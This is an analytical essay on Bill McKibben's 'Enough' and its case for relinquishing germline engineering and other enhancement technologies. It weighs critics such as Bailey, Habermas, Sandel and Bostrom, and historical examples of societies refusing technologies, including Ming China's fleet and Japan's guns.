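# Bill McKibben's Enough (2003) and the case for relinquishing human-enhancing technologies

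## What the book argues and where it draws the line

In *Enough: Staying Human in an Engineered Age* (2003), the American environmental writer Bill McKibben argues for relinquishment, which means deliberately not developing or using a possible technology because of what it would do. He wanted people to relinquish the genetic enhancement of their children (raising a capacity beyond health, rather than treating a disease) and the most far-reaching forms of robotics, artificial intelligence and nanotechnology. Transhumanists, who hold that people should be free to use technology to exceed human biological limits, opposed him, as did libertarians who thought the choice belonged to parents. People who oppose using technology to alter human nature are usually called "bioconservatives", a term that fits McKibben only if it covers the political left. He told the science writer Ralph Brave, in Salon's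 *Human beings, as currently constituted, are good enough* (2003), that he wrote to persuade progressives, and he counted Greenpeace among his allies.

### From wild nature to human nature

McKibben had made his name with *The End of Nature* (1989), the first book on climate change for a general audience, according to Scientific American's *Bill McKibben's Eaarth, Part 1*. Besides discussing physical damage, the book argued that carbon dioxide from human activity had altered the weather everywhere. The wind still blew, McKibben wrote, "but no longer from some other sphere, some inhuman place". A walker might feel no difference, but for McKibben the wind's origin was a large part of why it mattered, and that had changed.

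In *Enough*, McKibben applies the same reasoning to people. A girl whose parents had bought her a cheerful temperament might feel as happy as anyone else, but she could never be sure the happiness was her own. In "Germline Warfare," his review for *The Nation*, Brave read the book as an extension of McKibben's earlier book, with human nature in place of wild nature. He also noticed a debt to Bill Joy.

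### Joy's argument for relinquishment

Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published a long essay called *Why the future doesn't need us* in *Wired* in April 2000. Joy (2000) dated his alarm to a 1998 conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to merge with robots and come close to immortality.

Joy's argument starts with how hard it had been to get the worst weapons of the twentieth century. A nuclear bomb required, at least for a time, closely guarded information and raw materials that almost nobody could obtain. Biological and chemical weapons tended to need large programmes. Joy thought that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would remove these barriers, because anyone with the right knowledge could use them without large facilities or rare materials. He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" and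 expected it to give individuals a power that only states had held.

Self-replication makes this worse because an engineered germ or a machine that copies itself, unlike a bomb that goes off once, can keep spreading after its maker loses control of it. Joy had spent 25 years working on computer networks, where runaway copying was a familiar nuisance that at worst took down a machine or a network. In the physical world, he feared an engineered plague that kills selectively and a robot species that makes evolved copies of itself. He thought computing power might make such robots possible by 2030. He also feared "gray goo", the nanotechnologists' nickname for tiny replicators that outcompete living things and reduce the biosphere to dust.

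The argument so far supports only caution, so Joy went through the alternatives to relinquishment. Leaving Earth would abandon most of its people, and the danger might well follow those who left. Eric Drexler, who popularised nanotechnology in the 1980s, had proposed a shield of protective nanomachines, a sort of immune system for the biosphere. Joy replied that such a system could develop autoimmune problems and attack the biosphere itself. He thought defences against engineered germs and robots would be about as dangerous as the things they guarded against, and would come too late anyway. The remaining option was to limit the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He specified knowledge because, if it is the only scarce ingredient, inspectors have no material such as uranium to track, and restraint has to begin earlier, in research.

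Joy cited as precedents the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons and the 1972 and 1993 treaties against biological and chemical arms. The reasoning had been close to his own, that such weapons take enormous effort to create and very little to copy. But he conceded that his three technologies have huge commercial markets and that their civil and military uses are hard to separate. Checking compliance would intrude on privacy and trade secrets on an unprecedented scale, and it would need scientists willing to report violations. Joy judged the problem difficult but solvable. How to solve it is less clear, since the 1972 treaty he took as a model had no system of inspection.

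### What McKibben changes

McKibben kept Joy's three technologies, his runaway replicators and his remedy, but changed what counts as the disaster. In Joy's main argument, harm comes from an accident or a murderer. In *More Than Enough*, a May 2003 article for the *Ecologist*, McKibben instead supposed that nanotechnology works just as its proponents hope and that the safeguards hold. He called this "both the best-case scenario and the worst-case scenario". Machines would then do all the work of survival, which troubled McKibben because he held that people get meaning from effort. He had in mind a neighbour who is deeply engaged in growing organic potatoes.

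Joy shared some of McKibben's concerns. He also doubted that a person downloaded into a machine would still be human, and he worried that genetic engineering would split humanity into unequal species. But a good enough shield would answer most of Joy's fears, while no safety measure would answer McKibben, who objects to what the technologies would do if they worked. McKibben therefore has a heavier burden of proof, because he has to show that people would be worse off for getting what they want, whereas Joy has to show that catastrophe is likely enough to worry about.

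### The technologies

In *Manipulating mankind*, Bazilchuk (2003) explained nanotechnology to Vermont newspaper readers as machines so small that engineers measure them in nanometres, or billionths of a metre. Joy and McKibben mostly had in mind a more ambitious idea, molecular nanotechnology, in which devices called assemblers would build products atom by atom. In McKibben's illustration, dirt goes in at one end and a steak comes out at the other. Semiconductor Digest's *McKibben misses opportunity by focusing on nonexistent 'bots'* quotes his guess in the book that people would first use an assembler to build more assemblers. The reviewer complained that McKibben never told his readers how many researchers dismissed molecular nanotechnology.

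The book's argument depends on the distinction between two genetic techniques. Somatic gene therapy changes genes in the body of an existing person, for instance by giving a patient working copies of a faulty gene. Her children do not inherit the change. Germline engineering changes the genes of an embryo, egg or sperm. Every cell of the resulting adult inherits the change, including the adult's own eggs or sperm, so it passes down the generations. Germline experiments on animals were common by 2003, though nobody had yet tried the technique on humans, as McKibben noted in an exchange with the libertarian journalist Ronald Bailey (McKibben and Bailey, in *Random Genes vs. Designer Kids*).

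In embryo selection, a clinic fertilises several eggs outside the body, tests the embryos for a disease, and transfers to the womb only those without it. This procedure, which doctors call preimplantation genetic diagnosis, alters no genes. Parents who use it can choose only among the combinations that their own genes offer, whereas an engineer could in principle add a gene that neither parent has.

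Even the novelist Margaret Atwood, who reviewed the book warmly for The New York Review of Books, confused two of the techniques. She described the selection of healthy embryos after in vitro fertilisation but called it "somatic gene therapy". McKibben accepts both, so the mistake does not reverse his verdict, but it obscures why embryo selection matters so much to him. Embryo selection lets parents avoid a disease without anyone altering an embryo's genes.

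### Where the line falls

Finn Bowring's review in The Independent has the clearest list of what the book permits. According to Bowring, McKibben cautiously accepts somatic gene therapy, preimplantation diagnosis, therapeutic cloning (making an early embryo from a person's body cell to harvest its stem cells) and limited nano-engineering, but rejects changes to the human germline, the birth of human clones, the conquest of mortality and self-replicating nanomachines. McKibben takes the same position on genetics in his own articles. In *Design-a-kid*, McKibben (2003) accepts somatic therapy and screening that spares a child cystic fibrosis or early-onset Alzheimer's disease. In genetics, then, he asks for fine-grained relinquishment, which means giving up a particular dangerous application while the wider field continues.

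Two healthy people can each carry one faulty copy of the gene that causes cystic fibrosis, a disease that clogs the lungs with mucus. On average, a quarter of their embryos will inherit both faulty copies and have the disease, half will be carriers, and a quarter will have no faulty copy. According to *Problems of Germline Therapy* (1998), a letter in *Nature*, one egg recovery could produce 10 to 20 embryos, which a clinic could screen at the eight-cell stage. Out of twelve, about nine would be free of the disease, and McKibben allows the couple to choose among them. If they conceive without testing and the child is ill, he allows somatic therapy. He does not allow a doctor to repair the gene in an affected embryo, even if the child would be just as healthy.

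This couple loses little by the refusal, since selection also gets them a healthy child. The *Nature* letter identifies couples who would lose a great deal. If both partners have cystic fibrosis themselves, every embryo inherits two faulty copies of the gene, so selection cannot help. Under McKibben's rule they can hope for somatic treatment of the child, use a donor's egg or sperm, or adopt. The letter rightly calls such cases very rare, but a defender of the rule ought to admit that it would leave these people worse off.

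McKibben's childhood friend Kathy died of cystic fibrosis, which gave him a personal reason to think about this. According to Talbott's *Me and My Double Helixes* (2003), McKibben considers germline repair for a disease like hers but backs away from it, fearing a world where someone is also "souping up her brains or regulating her temper". He thinks repair would easily lead to enhancement because "There's no obvious line between repair and improvement", as quoted in Salon's *Faster! Stronger! Less human!* (2003). The Salon reviewer counters that society can draw whatever line it wants, and already treats abortion at eight months differently from abortion at three.

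That is a fair reply to the claim that a law cannot rest on a blurred boundary, but it is a weaker answer to the worry about enforcement. An official can establish how far along a pregnancy is, but Norgaard (2004) points out in *Posthuman Enough* that correction and enhancement would use much the same techniques, in any of thousands of small laboratories. A ban on altering embryos is easier to police than a rule about why a clinic altered them, and this seems to me the best practical argument for putting the line at the germline.

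McKibben is more willing to accept embryo selection than embryo engineering. Chessa's *Enough* (2004), a review in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, reports that he admits the line between screening for disease and screening for suboptimal traits is murky (pp. 132–7), but still thinks society can use selection without sliding into enhancement. So he trusts clinics to judge purposes when they select embryos but not when they engineer them. Selection can do less than engineering, which justifies some of this difference but hardly all of it. When Brave asked in the Salon interview about a would-be parent with a high risk of diabetes, McKibben reserved selection for a "truly tragic disease" that genes determine, and rejected engineering against problems that might develop someday. His permitted list includes early-onset Alzheimer's, which strikes adults, so his criteria are severity and genetic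 certainty rather than age of onset. He did not say who would apply them.

### Threshold issues and the power to refuse

A person could draw the same line without sharing any of McKibben's views about effort and meaning. Eric Lander, who led the team that decoded the largest part of the human genome, told a conference in 2000 that he would ban germline therapy outright. The Nation reported that Lander was not sure people should never attempt it, but he thought the threshold so fateful that society should have to repeal a ban first.

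McKibben's own case for relinquishment rests on what he calls threshold issues, which are so large that everything is different once people pass a certain point. He names nuclear weapons, climate change and germline engineering. In *Design-a-kid* he explains that rifles extended bows and arrows, and people could think about both in some of the same ways, but nuclear weapons raised the question of the end of the world. He told Brave that germline engineering has one advantage over climate change, in that "we haven't done it yet". Nobody would have to rebuild an economy to stop it. He expected legislation eventually, but in *Author Bill McKibben*, an August 2003 VOA interview, he emphasized more the public conversation that would have to come first, as the argument over civil rights had come before the Voting Rights Act.

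Global warming, nuclear weapons and germline engineering are an odd set of thresholds to group together. Warming is gradual, and a single engineered baby would change almost nothing outside one family. The threshold McKibben has in mind for germline engineering is a change in self-understanding, after which people would see themselves as "an endlessly improvable species". Nuclear weapons also fit poorly with his warning in *Design-a-kid* that, once people start down this path, there will be "no way, and no reason, to turn back". Governments crossed the nuclear threshold in 1945, but nobody has dropped another bomb since Nagasaki, a fact McKibben himself finds encouraging. To keep the parallel, he needs to show that germline engineering would damage people's capacity to stop. He argues that it would, because a person designed for more speed would always choose more speed. His critics pressed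 him hard on how far genes could fix a character in that way.

The human capacity to refuse is central to the book. "We can decide not to do something that we are able to do," McKibben writes on page 205, in a passage that Talbott quotes, and he thinks this makes humans unique. In *Design-a-kid*, he compares people with the beavers behind his house. If someone pulls a few logs from their dam, the sound of trickling water brings them out within minutes to mend it. People build dams too, but they have also kept one out of the Grand Canyon, and in 1999 they blew up a working one on the Kennebec River in Maine to let the fish through. McKibben uses these examples to answer those who call enhancement inevitable because humans by nature push on. If restraint is also part of human nature, a society can refuse enhancement without going against that nature.

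McKibben's argument that restraint is uniquely human works as a reply to claims of inevitability, provided that societies really can refuse technologies. He offers historical cases of refusal, including the Amish. But the argument doesn't help decide what to refuse. Editing genomes is also uniquely human, so being uniquely human cannot by itself make restraint the better choice. Norgaard raises a related difficulty against the political theorist Francis Fukuyama, citing David Hume's point that nobody can deduce an "ought" from an "is". McKibben has never given up the argument. In *Regular Old Intelligence is Sufficient*, written twenty years after the book, he returned to his example of beavers, added bees, and applied the same reasoning to chatbots, in support of slowing their development by whatever peaceful means people could find.

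## Would enhancement empty a life of meaning?

McKibben's main objection to germline engineering is that it would deprive the engineered person's life of meaning. He argues mostly through imagined children. On page 47 of *Enough*, in a passage that Talbott quotes, the girl with the purchased cheerfulness is sixteen and may be falling in love for the first time, or an artificial chromosome may be raising her serotonin. If her parents also bought her extra intelligence, she cannot be sure that even her doubts are hers. On the next page McKibben, a keen runner, decides that running would have lost its meaning for him if his parents had altered his body for speed. A mother who loves the piano has her daughter engineered to play even better than she does, and the daughter never knows whether devotion or proteins move her fingers. Another girl, whom Chessa quotes from pages 59–60, works hard at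 school but will "always know she was specced for good grades".

Written out in steps, the argument is this:

1. What a person feels and achieves gives her life meaning only if she can regard it as her own.
2. Someone engineered for a trait cannot regard what comes of that trait as her own.
3. People in modern societies have few other sources of meaning left.
4. So engineering would leave the engineered person's life with little or no meaning.

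McKibben bases his claim about modern societies on a long history of loss. People once learned who they were from church, village, family and the natural world. Then, in his account, the car pulled people out of their communities, television cut them off from their neighbours, and mass divorce made every family less certain. Only the individual self remains, and he calls freeing people from their own DNA "one liberation too many". Talbott noticed that McKibben treats the earlier losses as things that simply happened to people, without explaining why this one should be a choice. George Gessert, reviewing the book for Leonardo Digital Reviews, doubted the premise itself, pointing out that Buddhist civilisations have flourished without cultivating a fixed inner self and without epidemics of meaninglessness. McKibben also seems to understate what is left, since the sixteen-year-old still has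 the boy even if she may not know where her cheerfulness comes from.

Most of the critics attacked the second step, which McKibben supports in two ways. The happy girl suffers from doubt. The minister's son on page 48, engineered for piety, either wonders all his life whether his faith is brainwashing or, if the gene's effect is strong enough, never wonders at all, in which case McKibben considers him a robot. The girl only has to know what her parents bought in order to doubt, but the son can be a robot only if genes control what a person believes. That requires a strong form of genetic determinism, the view that genes fix a person's character and abilities.

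### Nobody chooses their genes

Chessa imagines Sally, a virtuoso pianist whose parents bought her no genetic enhancements. Sally could also worry that her genes deserve the credit for her playing. If that thought did serious harm, people would already be suffering from it. Mostly they aren't, so Chessa sees no reason to expect engineered people to fare worse. This answers the worry about the robot, because a gene has the same effect whoever put it there. It is less conclusive about the doubting girl, because Sally has nobody to suspect of designing her talent. Chessa suggests some harms that design itself might add, such as the pressure of parents' expectations or guilt that spreads from parent to child, but complains that McKibben never developed them systematically.

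McKibben's schoolgirl example has another problem. According to Chessa, he expects engineered children to take no credit for success but to feel guilty about failure, because they were given the aptitude and only a lack of will could explain failing. But if the girl can fail through lack of will, then her will was not engineered, and she deserves some of the credit when she succeeds.

According to Salon's reviewer, McKibben thinks people discover what they are made of in the 23rd mile of a marathon. Bailey replied in *Enough Already*, a hostile review of the book in Reason, that a climber with boosted strength would find harder climbs, and that nobody thinks ropes and pitons spoil the experience. Likewise, a faster runner would reach the 23rd mile sooner, but it would presumably still hurt.

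McKibben hedged on the biology. He granted on page 13 that genes probably do not work as simply as the standard models suggested, but insisted on page 14 that they matter a great deal, since half or more of the variability in human intelligence comes from heredity. That figure describes differences across a population. It does not mean that genes determine how any one child turns out, or that she could do nothing about it. Bailey cited identical twins, who share all their genes but whose intelligence, personality and weight correlate at only 60 to 70 percent.

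Talbott, who edited the newsletter *NetFuture* and disliked genetic engineering as much as McKibben did, made the most damaging version of the objection. "An entity that can be programmed is already an automaton," he wrote, so if altered DNA can replace a person's self, unaltered DNA has been doing so all along. McKibben had accepted the engineers' picture of a person, and Talbott thought this would help them, because people who believe they are their DNA will want better DNA for their children. Talbott added that parents also shape a child's body and confidence through diet, encouragement and sometimes abuse, so McKibben's reasoning implies that a life irreversibly shaped by an abusive parent is to that extent meaningless.

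Talbott took the girl's ability to doubt as evidence of a self that stands apart from its chemistry. Anyone might ask, in the same way, whether a good mood is really her own or comes from a good lunch. His argument seems right as far as it goes, but it would not make the doubt any more pleasant to live with.

### Consent and the power of parents

McKibben answered the point about unchosen genes in his exchange with Bailey, where he tried to persuade libertarians that designing a child infringes liberty more than anything they already oppose. He stressed that another person makes the choice and that it is permanent. Many patients on Prozac had wondered whether they or the drug were responsible for how they felt, and some stopped taking it for a while to find out, which a child with altered serotonin genes could not do. McKibben cited the biologist Leroy Hood, who had told a conference that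 engineers could not make every change to complicated traits reversible. Children can rebel against their upbringing, he added, but "no one can rebel against the proteins their cells produce".

Bailey replied that nobody consents to being born or to their genes, so lack of consent does not set the engineered child apart. He proposed asking whether a reasonable person would agree to the trait. Such a person would surely accept 20 extra IQ points, immunity to colon cancer and the common cold, or protection from morbid depression. As for rebellion, a child engineered to have genes for perfect pitch is as free to ignore music as anyone who got the same genes by luck.

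Bailey has the stronger case on most of these points. Unchosen genes are as permanent as chosen ones, and nobody can rebel against the proteins they produce either. But his test helps parents less than he implies. McKibben's favourite example came from Gregory Stock, a supporter of the technology, who expected devout parents to want their children to be more devout. It is hard to see how a reasonable person with no religion yet could consent to that in advance. Bailey admitted that some parents would misuse the technology but opposed having a government agency control it, so it is unclear who would apply the test.

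McKibben's reply now rests only on the other person's intention, and he never explained why that intention should matter so much when the gene is the same.

### Two attempts to supply the missing difference

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas offers an explanation in *The Future of Human Nature* (2003). Parents bring up a child by talking to her, and even if she is too young to weigh their reasons at the time, she can later revisit those reasons, argue, and break away. She cannot argue with a genetic programme. If she dislikes what her parents intended, she can interpret the intention but cannot undo it, and she may stop seeing herself as the "undivided author" of her life. The relationship also stays unequal after she grows up, because she can never design her parents in turn.

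Habermas argues more carefully than McKibben. He accepts that a girl who embraces the musical talent her parents chose need not feel alienated. He worries about cases where her plans conflict with theirs, which nobody can rule out beforehand. He makes an exception for preventing extreme evils, where parents can safely presume the child's consent.

Thomas Nagel and Thomas McCarthy asked Habermas why it should matter to a person whether her genes came from a designer or from nature and her parents' choice of partner. Habermas answered that parents who choose a child's genes can be held to account for them. A would-be athlete, for example, could demand to know why her parents picked a talent for mathematics. When critics compared this with drilling a small child at tennis, he agreed that some early training is just as irreversible and said that it deserves the same criticism. Dieter Birnbacher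 doubted that anyone would regret a gain in something as general as memory or intelligence. Habermas replied that forgetting can be a blessing, that cleverness provokes envy, and that parents cannot even know whether a mild handicap might turn out to be an advantage. This last reply is weak, because parents cannot know that an ordinary memory will suit the child better, either.

Habermas's talk of programming also led critics to accuse him of determinism. A Metapsychology review of his book *The Future of Human Nature* objected that the genome is one developmental resource among many. Wienmeister (2022) defends him in *Rereading Habermas in Times of CRISPR-cas*, arguing that such criticism wrongly treats his case as one about empirical conditions and about means and ends. Habermas does say that the intention is what matters to the person's sense of herself, but she has less to resent if the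 gene leaves her free to ignore that intention.

The transhumanist philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this point in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005), arguing that a woman whose parents selected her genes has as much choice over her life as if chance had selected them, and more if the genes widened her abilities. If she wrongly felt oppressed by her origins, that would be a harm to weigh against the diseases and limitations of an unmodified genome. Bostrom recalled that in the 1970s some people predicted that children conceived by in vitro fertilisation would suffer severe psychological damage on learning where they came from. The predictions proved entirely false. He also argued that if playing Mozart to pregnant women made their children more musical, nobody would ban it to spare the children from learning that their parents had planned their talent.

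In vitro fertilisation is only partly relevant as a precedent, because those parents wanted a child but did not specify her temperament. Playing Mozart to an unborn child is a better example, since the parent intends to shape the child, the effect is lasting, and the child cannot discuss it. Someone who finds this harmless has to explain why altering a gene for the same talent would be harmful. Habermas could say that the music is harmless only because its effect is slight, but then his objection depends on how strongly an intervention steers a life, and a gene for general good health hardly does so.

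The American political philosopher Michael Sandel, in *The Case Against Perfection* (2004), rejected the argument that designing children violates their autonomy. He pointed out that children who aren't designed are no freer, since their genes are set by a genetic lottery, and that the argument cannot explain unease about adults who enhance themselves. He argued that the harm lies in the parents' desire to master the mystery of birth, which spoils what he calls, borrowing from the theologian William F. May, an "openness to the unbidden", a willingness to love the child who happens to arrive.

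Sandel and McKibben reach similar conclusions from nearly opposite premises. McKibben thinks engineering makes effort less meaningful. Sandel calls engineering "high-tech striving" and thinks people already overrate effort. He notes that nobody believes a mediocre basketball player who trains harder than Michael Jordan deserves more acclaim. Sandel's argument therefore doesn't help the girl of sixteen, whose happiness might be entirely her own even if her parents were wrong to buy it. He also accepts that his argument condemns pushy parents who hire private tutors, so it is an odd basis for treating genes as a special case.

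Neither philosopher supports drawing the line at germline modification. Sandel sees nothing wrong with medicine that prevents illness. Habermas is uneasy about the embryo selection that McKibben permits, but he would accept genetic repair of severe inherited disease, preferably in somatic cells. Their arguments apply to enhancement, and most strongly to parents who choose a child's character.

### The arms race

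Another of McKibben's arguments doesn't depend on a theory of the self. In a passage Gessert quotes, he writes that once some parents enhance their children, "there won't be moral decisions, only strategic ones", because declining would look like neglect. The competition would also never end. He told VOA that a couple who upgraded one child might find better upgrades on sale by the time they had another, and he expected the older child to become obsolete. Chessa asks why an employer would keep workers with older enhancements if the newer ones are always better.

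This argument works best for a positional good, something whose value to its owner depends on having more of it than others. Height is close to a pure case, because if every short child grew taller, one of them would still be the shortest. Sandel reports that by 1996 about 40 percent of American prescriptions for human growth hormone were for unapproved uses, as doctors began treating short children who had no medical problem.

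Suppose, with invented figures, that two equally able children compete for one college place worth \$100,000. If they tie, the college draws lots. Each family can buy its child 20 IQ points for \$20,000. The table shows each family's expected gain after paying, first if the points matter only for winning the place, and then if they are also worth \$35,000 to the child whatever anyone else does.

| | Neither buys | One buys | Both buy |
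|---|---|---|---|
| Only rank matters | \$50,000 each | \$80,000 for the buyer, nothing for the other | \$30,000 each |
| Intelligence also has value in itself | \$50,000 each | \$115,000 for the buyer, nothing for the other | \$65,000 each |

In both rows, each family does better by buying, whatever the other does, so both buy. When only rank matters, the children are still tied and each family is \$20,000 poorer, so a ban binding both families would help them. When intelligence has enough value in itself, the same ban costs each family \$15,000. Both families gain from the race if the points are worth more than \$20,000 apart from rank.

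How strong McKibben's argument is therefore depends on the trait. A strong immune system is just as useful when the neighbours have one, and may be more useful, since they pass on fewer infections. Intelligence is somewhere in between. But the table also counts against Bailey, who tells people who dislike these technologies to decline them and leave others alone, because the family that declines gets nothing in either row. Sandel thinks the arms race is not decisive by itself, because a government could subsidise enhancement for the poor and tax those who buy extra height. That might spread the cost, but it would not stop the race.

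### Rich genes and equal votes

McKibben took his picture of inequality from an enthusiast for enhancement, the Princeton biologist Lee Silver. According to Gessert, Silver speculated that by 2350 a tenth of society might be genetically enhanced "GenRich" who controlled the economy and the media, while the rest were "Naturals". By 2600 there might be four human species. McKibben feared that political equality could not survive once people were no longer equal in fact.

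Bailey replied in Reason that prices fall, so safe enhancement would eventually give poor children the genes that lucky children already have, and inequality would shrink. He added that people have never been equal in strength or intelligence. They have equal rights because they are moral agents who can tell right from wrong, an ability that does not depend on IQ. Bostrom similarly doubted that society would divide into two camps. He expected a continuum of ability, and noted that the tallest 90 percent of people could already enslave the shortest tenth if they chose to.

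Bailey has the stronger argument on rights, but his point about prices is less secure. If enhancements improve every few years, as they do in the arms-race argument, then even with falling prices the poor will be getting last decade's version when the rich are buying this year's. The gap will close only if improvement slows down or governments pay for everyone. McKibben doubted that public funding would come. When Salon's interviewer mentioned James Watson's hope of engineering people against epidemics such as AIDS, McKibben answered that the world would not spend 50 cents a year on bed nets against malaria, let alone put fertility clinics across poor countries.

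Successful people have a reason to share with others because their talents are partly luck. Sandel feared that they would feel this less if somebody had chosen their talents, and equal votes would not prevent that. They might feel it less, but they would be mistaken, because a child whose parents bought her 20 IQ points did no more to earn them than another child did to earn inherited intelligence or an inherited house.

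### Living for ever

McKibben's last target, immortality, filled him "with blackest foreboding". He thought it would cut people off from the rest of creation, where everything dies, and take away their sense that there is a right time for anything. "Without mortality, no time," he wrote, and the future would stretch ahead "endlessly flat". Atwood, in The New York Review of Books, agreed and added that there would be no more stories if life were endless, because stories need endings.

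Bailey answered that people could try it and see, since medicine will extend lives well before it can make them endless. Each generation can therefore learn from experience whether the extra decades are worth having. He called immortality a self-correcting problem because "Death always remains an option" for anyone who finds those decades empty.

The phrase is glib, because ending one's life is much harder than turning down a treatment, and may be hardest when family and friends plan to go on living. If long life required regular treatment, though, people could decline the next course, much as McKibben's Prozac patients took breaks from the drug. He objected to designing children because someone else would make a choice for them that they could not reverse. An adult who accepts another thirty years chooses for herself. She also remains mortal, so McKibben's argument about endless time gives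 her no reason to refuse.

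## Can a society refuse a technology? The historical cases

An adult can turn down a longer life on her own, but McKibben wanted whole societies to refuse germline engineering because he thought families would race each other to use it. Supporters of the technology told him that no society could refuse it. He answered with three examples: Ming China gave up its ocean voyages, Tokugawa Japan gave up guns, and the Amish still turn down tractors and home telephones. James McWilliams, in the Texas Observer's *The End of Genetic Innocence*, considered all three examples a stretch and added that McKibben readily admitted it.

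### China's treasure fleet

Between 1405 and 1433 the Ming admiral Zheng He led seven expeditions across the Indian Ocean, and some of the ships reached Arabia and East Africa. In McKibben's account, as given in Bailey's review in Reason, the emperors then burned the fleet, destroyed its records and made it a capital offence to build a boat with more than two masts, and so "a great people turned its back on a promising technology".

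Chessa dates the refusal to 1424, and the Hongxi Emperor did cancel the voyages that year, on the day he took the throne. But he kept the fleet and posted it to guard Nanjing, and his successor sent it out for a seventh voyage. The expeditions stopped for good only after the fleet returned in 1433.

Historians still disagree about why China ended Zheng He's voyages. In *A Global Mission Refused?*, written for history teachers, Everdell surveys their books and treats every answer as tentative. The state paid for the voyages and got little money back, and building the ships used up timber. Confucian officials distrusted merchants and foreigners, and also competed for influence with the court's eunuchs, including Zheng He. McKibben's claim that the Chinese chose "progress within tradition" fits the officials' distrust of trade, but not the budget or the court rivalry.

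The emperor owned the ships, so he could end the expensive voyages by no longer paying for them. Private trade was profitable and much harder to stop. The dynasty's founder had restricted it in 1371, a generation before Zheng He sailed, but smugglers evaded the rules for nearly two centuries. In 1567 the government lifted the ban and made one of the smugglers' harbours, Yuegang, a legal port for overseas trade. Chinese merchants went on sailing to India and East Africa long after the treasure fleet had stopped. If parents paid fertility clinics to enhance their children, that would be more like the private trade than the state voyages.

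### Japan and the gun

Most English-language accounts of Japan's refusal of guns go back to *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) by Noel Perrin, an English professor at Dartmouth College. *A Giant Step Back* (Watt, 1979) retells the story. Portuguese sailors brought the first guns in 1543, and Japanese smiths copied them so fast that one army fielded 10,000 gunners in 1575. According to Perrin, the country gave up guns from 1603 on. The samurai had spent their careers mastering the sword and resented quickly trained peasants who could shoot them, so the government made gunmaking a state monopoly and allowed very little production. This lasted until Commodore Perry's American ships arrived in 1853. Japan's rulers saw that they could not hold off foreigners with medieval weapons, and eventually rearmed.

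In an afterword, Perrin had already disputed the claim that once people learn how to alter DNA they will inevitably do it, and he offered Japan as proof that people can control technology. Watt, a historian, doubted that a closed feudal country in a long period of peace could prove so much.

Japanese historians dispute the claim that Japan gave up the gun. Enomoto's *Giving Up the Gun?* (2018) collects their evidence that guns never disappeared. The lord of Kumamoto surveyed parts of his domain and found 1,630 guns in villagers' hands in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers owned more than 1,000 guns and warriors only 200. Villagers used them against boar, deer and other animals. After a rebellion in 1637–8, one lord confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels, and his successor gave them back.

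People still had guns, but they mostly stopped shooting each other. In 1610 the shogunate, Japan's military government, threatened to wipe out any village whose members fought over land or water with guns, bows or spears. Lords and villagers also kept to an informal understanding not to fire on each other, and even in most uprisings villagers fired their guns only as signals. Villages handled the daily controls by registering guns and sealing those no longer in use. One village refused to renew a man's permission because it judged him selfish. According to Enomoto, these controls worked fairly well until the nineteenth century, when more people lost their land and some became outlaws with illegal guns.

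Alexander Astroth still defends Perrin. *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* (lupusyonderboy, 2021) quotes him as arguing that the shogunate deliberately ended the manufacture and improvement of guns. Enomoto's records of repairs and replacements make a complete end to manufacture hard to believe, but the shogunate could have held back new designs while villagers kept their old matchlocks.

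The corrected history fits McKibben's proposal on genetics better than Perrin's version does. McKibben would allow gene therapy for patients but forbid using the same science to alter embryos, much as Japanese villages allowed guns for hunting but forbade them in quarrels. The villages' rule was easier to enforce, though, because everyone could hear a gunshot and neighbours knew who owned the guns, whereas a clinic could alter an embryo without anyone outside noticing.

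### The Amish

The Amish are a Christian group who live mostly in the rural United States. Each congregation of a few dozen families sets its own rules and judges new devices by what Atwood, in The New York Review of Books, called "social and spiritual criteria". Many congregations keep telephones out of the house, where they might replace visits, but let neighbours share one in a hut outside. If a baptised member breaks the rules and will not repent, the others shun him. The telephone rule is roughly a century old and still in force, though congregations do amend their rules.

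Bailey thought the Amish case proved the opposite of what McKibben wanted it to prove. The Amish live in an open society, where they choose their own technologies, don't impose those choices on anyone else, and are free to leave their community. People who dislike genetic enhancement, he argued, could likewise refuse it for themselves without a national ban.

He is right that a minority can abstain, but an Amish farmer's congregation decides about the telephone for all its members, because how often neighbours visit each other depends on how many of them have a phone. The evangelical theologian Russell Moore, in *Enough Is Not Enough*, quotes McKibben making the same point about television. A family can keep its set in the closet, McKibben writes, but "you still live in a TV society".

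*Liberation Biology, Lost in the Cosmos*, published in The New Atlantis, answers a later version of Bailey's argument. It argues that the Amish are a marginal group in a society whose direction they cannot influence, and that if parents who conceived in the ordinary way became equally marginal, the majority would have coerced them without passing any law. It predicts that refusing enhancement will become as taboo as refusing to vaccinate a child. That may well happen, but a ban also coerces people, and more openly. Defenders of a ban still have to show that parents would lose more by being outcasts than by being forbidden to enhance their children.

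### Nuclear weapons

Atwood lists the atomic bomb among McKibben's examples, and Kirkus Reviews summarises him as saying that people reined in technology "with nuclear arms". Nine countries still have the weapons, but none has used them in war since 1945, partly because their leaders have feared that an enemy would strike back. Under the non-proliferation treaty, inspectors also track uranium and plutonium in countries that have agreed not to build bombs.

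Neither method would do much to enforce a germline ban. A country that enhanced its children would not expect its neighbours to destroy it in return, and inspectors could not track embryos the way they track uranium. South Africa is a closer precedent for relinquishment, because it built six nuclear bombs and then dismantled them around 1990. That shows a government can give up a powerful technology it already has, although South Africa had few remaining enemies to use the bombs against.

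### Who decides, and when

Bailey objected mainly that rulers, not "a great people", had made the decision in China and Japan. He wrote that the Ming emperors wanted nothing to disturb their hold on their subjects, and that Japan's peasants did not relinquish firearms themselves; "their masters did it for them". In his Christian Science Monitor review, *Please, sir, could I have less?*, Steven Martinovich reports that McKibben himself admits that only authoritarian governments have had much success in denying progress.

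The complaint holds for China, but on Japan Bailey relied on the same story as McKibben. The villagers Enomoto describes often had more guns than their masters did, and they helped run the gun controls. Japan was not a democracy, but its restraint depended on a lot of local cooperation as well as the threat of massacre.

McKibben wanted the public to make the choice, rather than have it decreed. "It's called politics," he wrote. "We will have to choose." Bailey answered that birth, disease and death are personal matters that voters have no business deciding. His argument is convincing when a parent's choice affects mainly her own family, as with protection against an inherited cancer. It is less convincing for a positional good such as height, where one family's purchase puts other families at a disadvantage.

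McKibben also replied that people in 2003 had an advantage over the Chinese, the Japanese and the Amish because "the technologies don't yet exist". His examples support him, though not in the way he meant, because Chinese merchants and Japanese villagers kept the ships and guns they already had. Nobody in 2003 had an enhanced child or a business that depended on selling enhancements.

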